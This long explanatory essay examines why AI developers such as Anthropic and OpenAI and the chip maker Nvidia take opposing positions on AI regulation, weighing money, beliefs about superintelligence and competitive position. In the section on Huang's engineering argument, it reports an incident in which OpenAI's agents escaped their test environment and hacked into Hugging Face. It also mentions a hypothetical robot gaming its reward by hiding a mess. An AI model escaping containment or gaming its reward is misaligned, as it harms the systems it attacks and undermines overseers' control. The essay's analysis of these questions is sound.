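# Why AI Company Leaders and Chip Makers Disagree About Regulation: Money, Beliefs About Superintelligence and Competitive Position

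## Who sells what, which rules are in dispute, and how to tell interest from belief

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Nvidia designs most of the chips they use. In 2026, leaders of model developers and of Nvidia took opposing positions on regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the development of more capable models. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked for US regulation and a US-China agreement. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until the company announced his resignation in November 2026, thought that existing laws were enough and that safety was mostly a matter for engineers.

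Huang said that people who build AI while spreading fear of it must have some other reason, though *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) also quotes him as admitting, "I don't know what their motives are." Critics of Anthropic had made a similar charge for years. They accuse it of "doom marketing", which means hyping a product as frighteningly powerful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Nvidia is open to the same suspicion, because it sells chips and would sell fewer if the AI industry slowed down.

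The split over regulation has three possible explanations. The first is money, since each company may want the rules that bring it the most profit. The second is belief, above all about whether superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) is close and dangerous. The third is competitive position, which is separate from the first because a rule can cost a company money and still leave it better placed against its rivals.

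### The supply chain and its money

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design processors and outsource most of the manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan. Micron and a few other firms make the memory. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy the finished hardware for their data centers and rent out compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Frontier developers rent that compute, train models on it and sell access to the models, often through the same cloud companies.

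Some companies occupy more than one link in the supply chain. Google designs its own AI chips, rents them out and trains its own frontier model, Gemini. Amazon has its own chips, Trainium, and its own models, Nova. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. So some of Nvidia's biggest customers are also building substitutes for its chips.

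NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about double the figure of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue, or 93%. "Hyperscale" customers, the few companies that operate the largest data centers, bought $60.1 billion of this, or 56% of data-center sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. NVIDIA still depends heavily on these customers, but less than it did a year earlier, when the growth rates in the filing imply that their share was nearly 70%. The share fell because sales to smaller clouds and to industrial and business customers almost tripled.

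Two other items in the filing bear on Nvidia's interest in regulation. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-center compute revenue from China. Its supply commitments, the orders it has placed with its own suppliers, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. If a new law reduced demand for compute, Nvidia would still be committed to those orders.

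Anthropic is much smaller and has grown very fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Those are Bloomberg's figures, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, relays in a long reading of the document that the company filed before selling shares to the public. Against this revenue stand very large promises to pay for compute. Working from the final prospectus, Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. (Counts from the October version of the filing came out lower. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the figure in that title, and Mowshowitz arrived at about $800 billion.)

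Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It can pay because the share sale left it with about $117 billion in new money, but it has little freedom to buy less. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage" (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026).

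OpenAI's finances are tighter. In 2025 it had revenue of $13 billion and spent $34 billion, according to Stan's (2026) summary of a Financial Times report, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In the first quarter of 2026 it took in $5.7 billion, spent $8.6 billion on research and development alone and burned $3.7 billion in cash. Those numbers come from 龙 (2026), *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by The Information. OpenAI then expected to burn $25 billion over the whole year. By early December it expected to burn $45 billion and had $750 billion of compute commitments running to 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). The compute target it gave investors rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, as Stan (2026) reported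 in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

Compute is income for Nvidia and a cost for Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could disagree about slowing down even if they all held the same beliefs. A rule that made all developers train less would reduce Nvidia's sales and give it nothing in return. It is harder to tell whether the developers would gain or lose. Each spends heavily partly because the others do, and a general limit would let all of them spend less. But they have already committed to buying compute, and their investors invested expecting growth.

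### Suppliers as shareholders

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Alongside the public offering, seven suppliers bought $26 billion of its stock: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an affiliate of TSMC. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). It was not Nvidia's first investment in the company. In November 2025 Nvidia had agreed to put in up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, in a deal that also had Anthropic buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia courted OpenAI as well. In September 2025 the two companies announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. (A letter of intent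 is a plan, and nobody should read that number as money paid.)

Amazon and Google hold far more of Anthropic than any chip maker does. Lichtenberg gives Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4% after the offering, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. Both companies rent computers to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models of their own. Anthropic told investors that its big cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Broadcom has similarly mixed ties to Anthropic on a smaller scale. It supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money for the rent and has owned about $1 billion of its shares since November.

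Suppliers cannot use their shares to vote for a change in what Anthropic says about regulation, because those shares carry a claim on profits but no vote on general matters. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Suppliers do have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent, though Zinner points out that this does not show anyone has used those rights as pressure. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' money against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal status allows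 the directors to give up profit but does not require them to.

The size of each stake matters more than its existence. Nvidia paid $10 billion, roughly two weeks of its net income, for about 0.7% of Anthropic. Even counting its earlier investment, Nvidia has far more at stake as a seller of chips than as a part-owner of Anthropic, so the shareholding is unlikely to soften its view of a rule that cuts chip sales. Amazon's and Google's interests are harder to determine. A rule that took a tenth off Anthropic's value would cost Amazon $16 billion on paper, but the same rule might help or hurt its cloud business and its own models. Google designs chips, rents out computing capacity, owns part of Anthropic and develops frontier models, so almost any position on regulation would serve some part of the company.

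### The rules in dispute

"Regulation" covers at least six different things in this debate, and a company can favor one while fighting another.

Transparency duties require a developer to publish how it manages safety risks and to report serious incidents, but the developer may still release whatever it likes. Under mandatory testing, a government body or an independent evaluator examines a model for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Licensing goes further, since the developer needs the government's permission to train or release a model. A testing law is in practice a licensing law if a bad result blocks release, and much of the heated argument in the debate comes from people treating the two as the same.

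Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods to other countries. The controls discussed here cover AI chips and the equipment for making them, and apply mainly to China. They restrict the chip maker directly, but affect developers only through their effects on foreign competitors and the domestic chip supply. Preemption means a federal rule that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. Its value to a company depends on what, if anything, Congress puts in place of the state laws.

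Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow. A company can slow down on its own, but then it falls behind. If several companies agree to slow down together, they may break the law, because agreements between rivals to limit output are highly suspect under competition law. Proposals for pacing therefore tend to come with a request for an antitrust waiver, which is government permission for competitors to coordinate in ways the law might otherwise forbid.

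### Why a company might ask for rules

People who suspect the developers' motives are drawing, knowingly or not, on an old body of economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued against the assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He held that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and gets it designed mainly for its own benefit, which later writers call regulatory capture. An industry can want four things from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, help against substitutes (or for complements), and fixed prices. As an example of a barrier, Stigler cited the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since 1938. Butter producers, similarly, would like the government to suppress margarine, a substitute, and encourage bread, a complement. The industry tends to win because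 each of its members gains a lot, while the cost is spread across millions of people who each lose too little to follow the proceedings.

Chips and AI models are complements in this sense, so Stigler's theory predicts that Nvidia will favor whatever leads more companies to build more models. The prediction is less clear for a leading developer, because a dominant company that asks for regulation may dislike the result. Stigler noted that regulation also has drawbacks for the industry. It gives outsiders a say in decisions, and it tends to give small firms more influence than their market share would, since they have votes and legislators of their own.

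Also, Stigler's theory is about which laws the political process produces, not about people's motives. He tested it on the limits that US states set on truck weights in the 1930s, and found that states where farmers ran more trucks allowed heavier ones. That result could hold even if every farmer's views about roads were sincere.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that durable regulation usually has both sincere supporters and supporters who profit from it. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had reason to like it because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The two groups didn't need to work together. The Baptists supplied a reason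 that politicians could give in public, while the bootleggers stood to profit.

The bootlegger's profit in Yandle's story has no bearing on whether the Baptists are right about Sunday drinking, so finding someone who profits from a rule is not a reason to dismiss the cause behind it. In the story, the two roles belong to different people, but in an AI company one person can fill both. A founder may be afraid of superintelligence and also own shares that would gain from a rule against it. Whether that founder is really a bootlegger or a Baptist may have no answer.

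In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule raises a large firm's costs but raises its smaller competitors' costs more, the competitors produce less and the market price goes up. At its old level of output, the large firm earns more whenever the price rises by more than its average cost does. For example, a firm might sell 100 units at $10 each that cost $6 each to make, for a profit of $400. A new rule adds $0.50 to its unit cost and $2 to its competitors'. The competitors cut back, and the price rises to $11. The firm now earns $4.50 a unit, or $450 on the same 100 units, though it can still truthfully complain that compliance is a burden. Unlike a price war, this tactic doesn't require the firm to lose money first. Salop and Scheffman's examples include mandatory product standards,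 which can shut out competitors at almost no cost to a firm that already meets them.

The idea applies easily to AI safety rules because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a law required a safety team and paperwork costing $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, but all the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. The mechanism works only if the rule applies to smaller competitors, which is easy to check in a real bill, though people who make this argument often don't. If the law exempts smaller competitors and binds only the largest developers, it raises costs for the companies that are supposed to profit from it.

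The table shows roughly what positions companies would take if only financial interest and competitive position mattered. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and change them. The developers are American unless the table gives another country.

| Rule | Leading developer | Trailing developer | Open-weight developer | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
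| Transparency duties | Mild support | Mild opposition | Mild opposition | Indifference |
| Mandatory testing | Support, if the tests resemble its own | Opposition | Strong opposition | Mild opposition |
| Licensing | Support, if confident of getting a license | Strong opposition | Strong opposition | Opposition |
| Export controls on chips | Support | Support | Support (opposition if Chinese) | Strong opposition |
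| Preemption of state laws | Depends on the federal replacement | Support | Support | Mild support |
| Pacing | Could go either way | Support if it binds only the leader | Support if it binds only the leader | Strong opposition |

Testing and licensing burden open-weight developers most because they cannot recall a model after releasing it, and an evaluator may hold them responsible for what other people turn it into. A chip maker would not need a license, but it would rather sell to a thousand developers than to five licensed ones, particularly when some of the five design their own chips. It also gains from open-weight models because everyone who runs one needs hardware. Nvidia's interest in these models became more direct in November 2026, when it disclosed an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. Export controls help American developers by holding back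 Chinese competitors and, perhaps, by leaving more chips for American buyers.

The table's predictions are weakest for the leading developer because many of them are conditional. Self-interest can explain, after the fact, anything that developer does about pacing, so it is a weak explanation. The predictions for the chip maker are firmer, but they don't separate interest from belief. If Nvidia opposes pacing, its interest and a sincere belief among its leaders that the danger is small would explain that about equally well. It is more useful to look at cases where a company's interest and its leaders' professed beliefs predict different positions.

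### Five tests

Motives are hidden, but dates, money and documents are less so. Five questions can be put to every company in the dispute:

1. Did the belief come before the stake?
2. Did the position move when the stake moved?
3. Does the position cost the speaker anything?
4. Do firms with the same interest but different beliefs take different positions?
5. Do private and public statements agree?

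All five are about why people say what they say. Whether someone has billions at stake or nothing doesn't settle whether they are right about superintelligence.

The first question is useful because someone who warned about AI before having an AI company was not doing it to promote the company, and old essays, emails and talks can often show whether they did. But people who expect AI to be enormously powerful are also the most likely to found AI companies, so early belief among founders is nearly what one would expect anyway. Early belief also doesn't settle which policy someone will support. Someone who has feared superintelligence for twenty years could sincerely back licensing, or pacing, or transparency alone, or could refuse to build it at all, and money may still decide which of those they pick. The question also doesn't apply equally to everyone. Nvidia was selling processors in the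 1990s, so it would be unfair to count it against Huang that he had a stake in computing before he had a view on AI regulation, since he could hardly have done otherwise.

Financial stakes have changed enough to make the second question useful. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. The valuation was $965 billion by June and $1.5 trillion in November. If policy positions follow money, a change that large should be visible in them. But the models were also improving during those months. A chief executive who grew more alarmed while revenue soared may have been reacting to the revenue or to what the new models could do, and the timing would be the same in either case.

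Close timing between a company's statement and a change in its financial interests can also mislead. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Some readers will see this as advertising the product's power to investors, while others will see a company warning investors, at a very bad time for itself, that its growth might need to stop. It is easier to tell interest from belief when a company's stake changes for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, such as a government suddenly closing an export market.

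A costly signal is an action that supports a stated belief because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold that belief. Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). The action has to cost the insincere more than the sincere, or at least more than the insincere would be willing to pay. Backing a law that costs a company $50 million and its competitors far more does not meet this condition, for the reason Salop and Scheffman gave. A conditional promise is also weak evidence. Anthropic's June suggestion to slow down applied only if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the deal, and such an offer costs a company nothing until everyone else accepts. A loss that a company takes alone and cannot recover from its competitors, such as a contract it gives up or a product it holds back, is better evidence. Even that shows only that the company wanted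 something more than it wanted the money, which could be safety or a reputation that attracts customers or researchers.

Comparing firms is the nearest thing here to an experiment. If interest explains everything, two companies in the same business with the same prospects should ask for the same rules, whatever their leaders believe about superintelligence. If they ask for different rules, belief becomes a more plausible cause. But no two of these companies are in the same situation. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, while OpenAI burned nearly that much in a single quarter. A year's pause would inconvenience Anthropic but could put OpenAI in crisis. There are also perhaps only half a dozen frontier developers, too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

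The last question depends on documents that companies did not write for the public, such as emails that come out in lawsuits or accounts of private lobbying. Investor filings are also useful, because securities law punishes companies for misleading investors. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its filing and, in his view, played down the danger a good deal. That emphasis differs from how its leaders talk elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because lawyers write such filings mostly to limit liability and make the company sound like a normal one.

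If people say the same thing in private as in public, they are less likely to be lying. But this doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe what suits them, because they would then say the same thing in a private email as on television.

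## What Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang have said about superintelligence

Amodei and Huang both expect AI to transform the world, so whether each "believes in superintelligence" doesn't explain their disagreement. The phrase can mean believing that superintelligence is achievable, that it is near, or that it is dangerous enough to need new law, and none of these beliefs implies the next. Someone could expect superintelligence within five years and think it about as dangerous as electricity, or think it a century away and want governments to start on a treaty now. Someone could also worry about the technology but trust existing law to deal with it, which is close to what Huang says.

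### How soon, and by what definition

Neither man disputes that superintelligence is achievable. Huang said in September 2026 that it already exists in narrow fields. *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026) reports his example from the All-In Summit, a technology conference. He said that he doesn't need a self-driving car to make him an omelette, and that it has a tenth of the human accident rate at driving. By that standard, a chess program is also superintelligent. Huang is vaguer about general superintelligence. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he allowed that a "God AI" might exist someday but said that no company was anywhere near it.

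Huang's and Amodei's dates are harder to compare because they refer to different things. Huang talks mostly about AGI (artificial general intelligence), which roughly means AI with human-level ability in all areas. Kahn (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that the term has no universally accepted definition. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" and defines it in some detail.

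| Date | Speaker | When | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Huang | Within five years | Test scores that roughly match a normal person's |
| March 2024 | Huang | Within five years | Scores on a chosen set of tests perhaps 8% better than most people's |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Possibly 2026, possibly much later | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and able to work alone for days or weeks |
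| Early 2025 | Amodei | Two to four years, with 70–80% confidence | Much the same |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Possibly one to two years | Better than humans at essentially everything |
| March 2026 | Huang | Now | Able to build a company worth $1 billion, even briefly |
| September 2026 | Huang | Now | No definition |

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI could start, grow and run a billion-dollar company. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He reasoned that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, so an AI might make a little app that a few billion people paid 50 cents each to use before the company went out of business. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

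On September 6, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He wrote that OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 Nvidia chips (300,000 in an earlier version, which he deleted), but didn't mention the billion-dollar test. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say this (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He clearly did, though Nvidia's stock fell 2% on the next trading day.

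Amodei bases his forecasts on scaling laws, the finding that models get better at all kinds of tasks as developers train them with more compute and data. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in early 2025, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that he and his colleagues had measured the trend when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and bet that it would still hold at $10 billion. He also admitted that progress might stop within months, and said people would then laugh at him for ten years. By January 2026 he had added a second reason for his forecasts, that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successors without human help.

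Amodei's short-term forecasts have tended to be too early. At the same event, he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Kahn (2026) found that this was largely true at Anthropic by the following January, but that AI was writing 20% to 40% of code at most other businesses (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*).

Huang makes the bolder claim about timing, since he says AGI is already here. But he means something much less capable than what Amodei expects, and they disagree about whether machines that outdo people at nearly everything are close.

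### Whether the danger calls for new law

Amodei was interested in AI safety before he started his company. In June 2016, when he worked at Google Brain, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, cover up a mess because its reward depends on seeing none, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping. The paper also covers how to supervise a system when checking all its work is impractical, and how to keep it reliable in settings unlike those it trained in.

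Parts of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei co-wrote in 2016, resemble what Huang was saying in 2026. The paper deliberately sets superintelligence aside, on the grounds that extreme scenarios are unnecessary and make the discussion speculative, and it calls for more research. It is good evidence that Amodei thought safety was a hard problem before he had a company to promote, but not that he already expected a catastrophe or wanted a law.

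Amodei's view hardened at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research. He left at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who became his co-founders. He told the CFR audience that they left because they didn't feel OpenAI's leaders were taking the consequences of scaling seriously. His host pointed out that a skeptic would call that marketing. Amodei answered that Anthropic had funded interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, for about four years before it had any commercial value. He said the company had also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT and took the market. The delay is stronger evidence that the concern was sincere, since Anthropic bore the loss alone. But this is Amodei's own account, and a young company can have other reasons for not releasing its first product.

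On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. In September 2025, he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Investors' valuation of Anthropic grew more than fortyfold from about $4 billion between the spring of 2023 and September 2025, while his stated estimate hardly changed. These estimates are rough, and he risks nothing by repeating one, but his belief doesn't appear to have risen or fallen with the company's value.

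Amodei has always seen benefits in AI as well as risks. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about the benefits, and suggests that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He wrote that he had kept fairly quiet about them partly because AI companies that dwell on the benefits sound like propagandists.

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers the dangers of AI. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, and says a security adviser would call this perhaps the most serious threat ever. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him at length on biological attacks that might kill millions and on AI-enabled dictatorship. It also quotes his warnings that AI companies could "brainwash" their users and that their governance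 needs "a lot of scrutiny".

Amodei was more cautious on policy in January than he became later. His January essay recommends starting with transparency laws and says that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because the method for building it is simple and somebody else would use it. By June Anthropic was asking for binding rules, and by September Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. He was already calling AI extremely dangerous in January, so the main change was in his view of what anyone could do about it.

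Huang's early position on regulation was milder than his later one. In September 2023 he and other technology executives attended a closed Senate forum. Senator Chuck Schumer, who ran it, said afterward that he had asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI and that everyone in the room had raised a hand. Nvidia signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments the same month, which, like the show of hands, required little of the company.

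In June 2025 Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that Amodei thought AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei, speaking to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, called the claim about Anthropic an outrageous lie. He also resented the label "doomer", since his father had died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later. In January 2026 Huang said on the podcast *No Priors* that respected people had done damage with doomer stories, and that companies asking governments for AI rules had deep conflicts of interest.

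In his most quoted remark, from the CBS interview of September 2026, he put the chance that 2030 would be the end of the world at 0%. The claim covers only four years and only the worst outcome, so it is compatible with a serious risk in 2035 or with a disaster that kills a million people. Hong also reports that he called concerns about AI safety legitimate.

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, wrote that Huang's position had hardened. At the All-In Summit, days before CBS released an excerpt of its interview with him, Huang had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. In the excerpt, he wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, regardless of anyone else. The change looks smaller in the full interview, where he added "but not faster than we should".

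Huang complains that the doomers' numbers have no science behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. Huang told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that this was irresponsible, and that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". His favorite example is Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, a profession that has since grown. The criticism is fair, and *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) notes that Hinton himself had told CNN that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". But Huang offered no research for 0% either. He can also be careless with other people's forecasts. According to 龙, the failed predictions he listed at the summit included one that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within six to nine months. If he meant Amodei's prediction, it gave a range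 of one to five years and covered only white-collar jobs.

### Huang's argument that safety is engineering

Huang made his fullest case in the interview with Klein. In *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a long Chinese account of the conversation by 冷眸 (2026), he describes an AI agent as software that makes a plan and optimizes toward an objective. He argues that programs have started and stopped other programs for decades, and that engineers have always used words like "spawn" and "kill" for this without anyone thinking the programs were alive. He said AI has electrical power but no willpower.

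If so, an AI that misbehaves is a faulty product, and engineers can find the fault. Klein brought up an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Huang saw two faults, according to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*. The testers hadn't isolated the agents properly, and they hadn't told the agents which ways of reaching the objective were off limits. His remedy is the one chip designers use. Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, which means checking that a design does what it should, and 20% into the design itself. Most AI labs put 80% into making models more capable, he said. He expects them to reverse the proportions and thinks the compute they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. (So Nvidia would sell chips for the remedy as well.)

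Huang takes the same view of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Software has long helped engineers design the computers that run the next generation of software. Huang grants that the loop is getting faster, but says a company still has to test each version and can decline to release it. If a lab can't contain even its experiments, he says, "we have to shut the labs down". Companies that ship unsafe products already face civil and possibly criminal liability, and he would add independent safety auditors like those in finance. He says he isn't against regulation as such. According to 董's *黄仁勋：AI"末日论"太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, Huang objects to labs that call their technology uncontrollable and then ask for relief from antitrust and product liability law.

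He has a point about liability relief, since a company that can't be sued has less reason to be careful. The comparison with chips is weaker. Engineers can verify a chip because they can write down what it should do and check the design against that specification. Nobody knows how to write one for a general-purpose model. Amodei had made a similar point to the CFR audience a year and a half earlier. He said that models aren't like code, which engineers can formally verify, and that their makers don't truly know what they can do until a million people are using them. If Amodei is right, a lab that spent 80% of its effort on testing would find more faults but could never show that it had found them all.

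Klein also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule against shipping unready products wouldn't have stopped them. Closing the lab would have, but Huang didn't explain who would close a lab that wanted to stay open. He relies on chief executives to hold back, and thinks they are as free to do so as a car maker with an unsafe car. But more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a letter saying that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Huang's own comparisons don't support his argument much, because the law requires car makers to meet federal safety standards and public companies to hire independent auditors.

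The best reply to the legal half of Huang's argument is in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), where the economist Steven Shavell worked out when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make companies careful. Lawsuits work better than rules when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator could. This favors Huang, because frontier developers surely do. Lawsuits work less well than rules when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Anthropic's shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so any damage beyond that falls on other people and gives the company no further reason to be careful, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

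None of this matters if the chance of such a disaster is zero. Huang's argument for relying on existing law therefore depends on his low estimate of the danger, and he can't use that argument to support the estimate.

### Who signed the 2023 and 2025 statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and Bill Gates. Huang did not, and neither did Lisa Su of AMD or Hock Tan of Broadcom. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a developer, didn't sign either, so the split between developers and chip makers isn't clean. A missing name is also weak evidence of a person's views, because busy executives ignore most petitions.

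In the October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, went much further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton signed again, and the other signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis did not sign this time, and neither did Huang or Su.

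The developers' leaders signed a statement that required no action from them, but not the one calling for a ban that would have ended their main project. Self-interest would explain this, but so would the view Amodei set out three months later, that a halt was impossible because others would carry on. The signatures do show that someone can rank AI with nuclear war as a danger and still decline to support a ban.

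### Selection or motivated reasoning

Amodei and Huang each hold beliefs that suit their company's business. This could be the result of selection, in which people's existing beliefs lead them to the job, or of motivated reasoning, in which the job shapes their beliefs.

Selection clearly explains part of the developers' position. Shane Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, including its dangers, two years before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Altman wrote about the danger before OpenAI existed, and Amodei's 2016 research agenda came before Anthropic. But selection doesn't make a group's beliefs accurate. Many people who feared AI stayed out of the industry. Those who now run AI companies feared it but trusted themselves to build it well, so as a group they are likely to overrate their own carefulness.

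Selection explains less about Huang's views. He has run Nvidia since 1993, so he can't have chosen the job because of what he believes about superintelligence. Motivated reasoning is a more plausible explanation in his case, but he may also be right, or may be generalizing from three decades in which testing made his products work.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, describes the best-known experiment on the subject. It paired students as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps, which a real judge had also read before setting an award. Each student privately guessed the award, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and the pair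 then had 30 minutes to settle. Delay cost both students money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's figure applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

The researchers varied only when the students learned which side they were on. In the half of the pairs that knew before reading the file, the plaintiff's guess at the award averaged $18,555 more than the defendant's, and 28% failed to settle. The other pairs read the file and wrote down their guesses before they learned their roles. Their guesses differed by $6,936, and only 6% failed to settle. Knowing their side had changed how the students read the evidence, since they were paid for accuracy and had no reason to slant their private guesses.

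The researchers assigned the roles at random, so selection can't explain the result. The experiment suggests that it matters whether people take on a role before or after they see the evidence, which favors Amodei on one point. He concluded that AI systems are hard to make safe before he had a safety-minded company to run, although he already worked in AI and so wasn't neutral. Since 2021 he has interpreted events as the head of Anthropic, just as Huang has interpreted them as the head of Nvidia. When Huang saw a couple of ordinary engineering faults in the escape of OpenAI's agents, he was like a student who knows he is the defendant before he opens the file.

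We can't use students who played for a few dollars over half an hour to estimate how far billions of dollars over many years would bias someone's judgment. But experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. For *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Xianghong Wang and Loewenstein asked practiced negotiators, the heads of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which nearby districts were comparable with their own. The districts the unions listed had average salaries about $700 higher than those the boards listed, and strikes were more likely where the two lists differed more.

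A bigger obstacle is that a plaintiff knows which answer would make them money. This is nearly as obvious for Huang, because customers buy the most chips if AI is already enormously powerful and poses no danger that would justify slowing down, and that is what he says. It isn't obvious at all for Amodei. Fear of AI could lead to laws that shrink his company, but it could also help sales. Kahn reports that Anthropic's work to prevent catastrophes has made its models more reliable, which businesses will pay for, and he reads the January essay as both a sincere warning and a very long marketing message. Quartz, more critically, called it a positioning statement.

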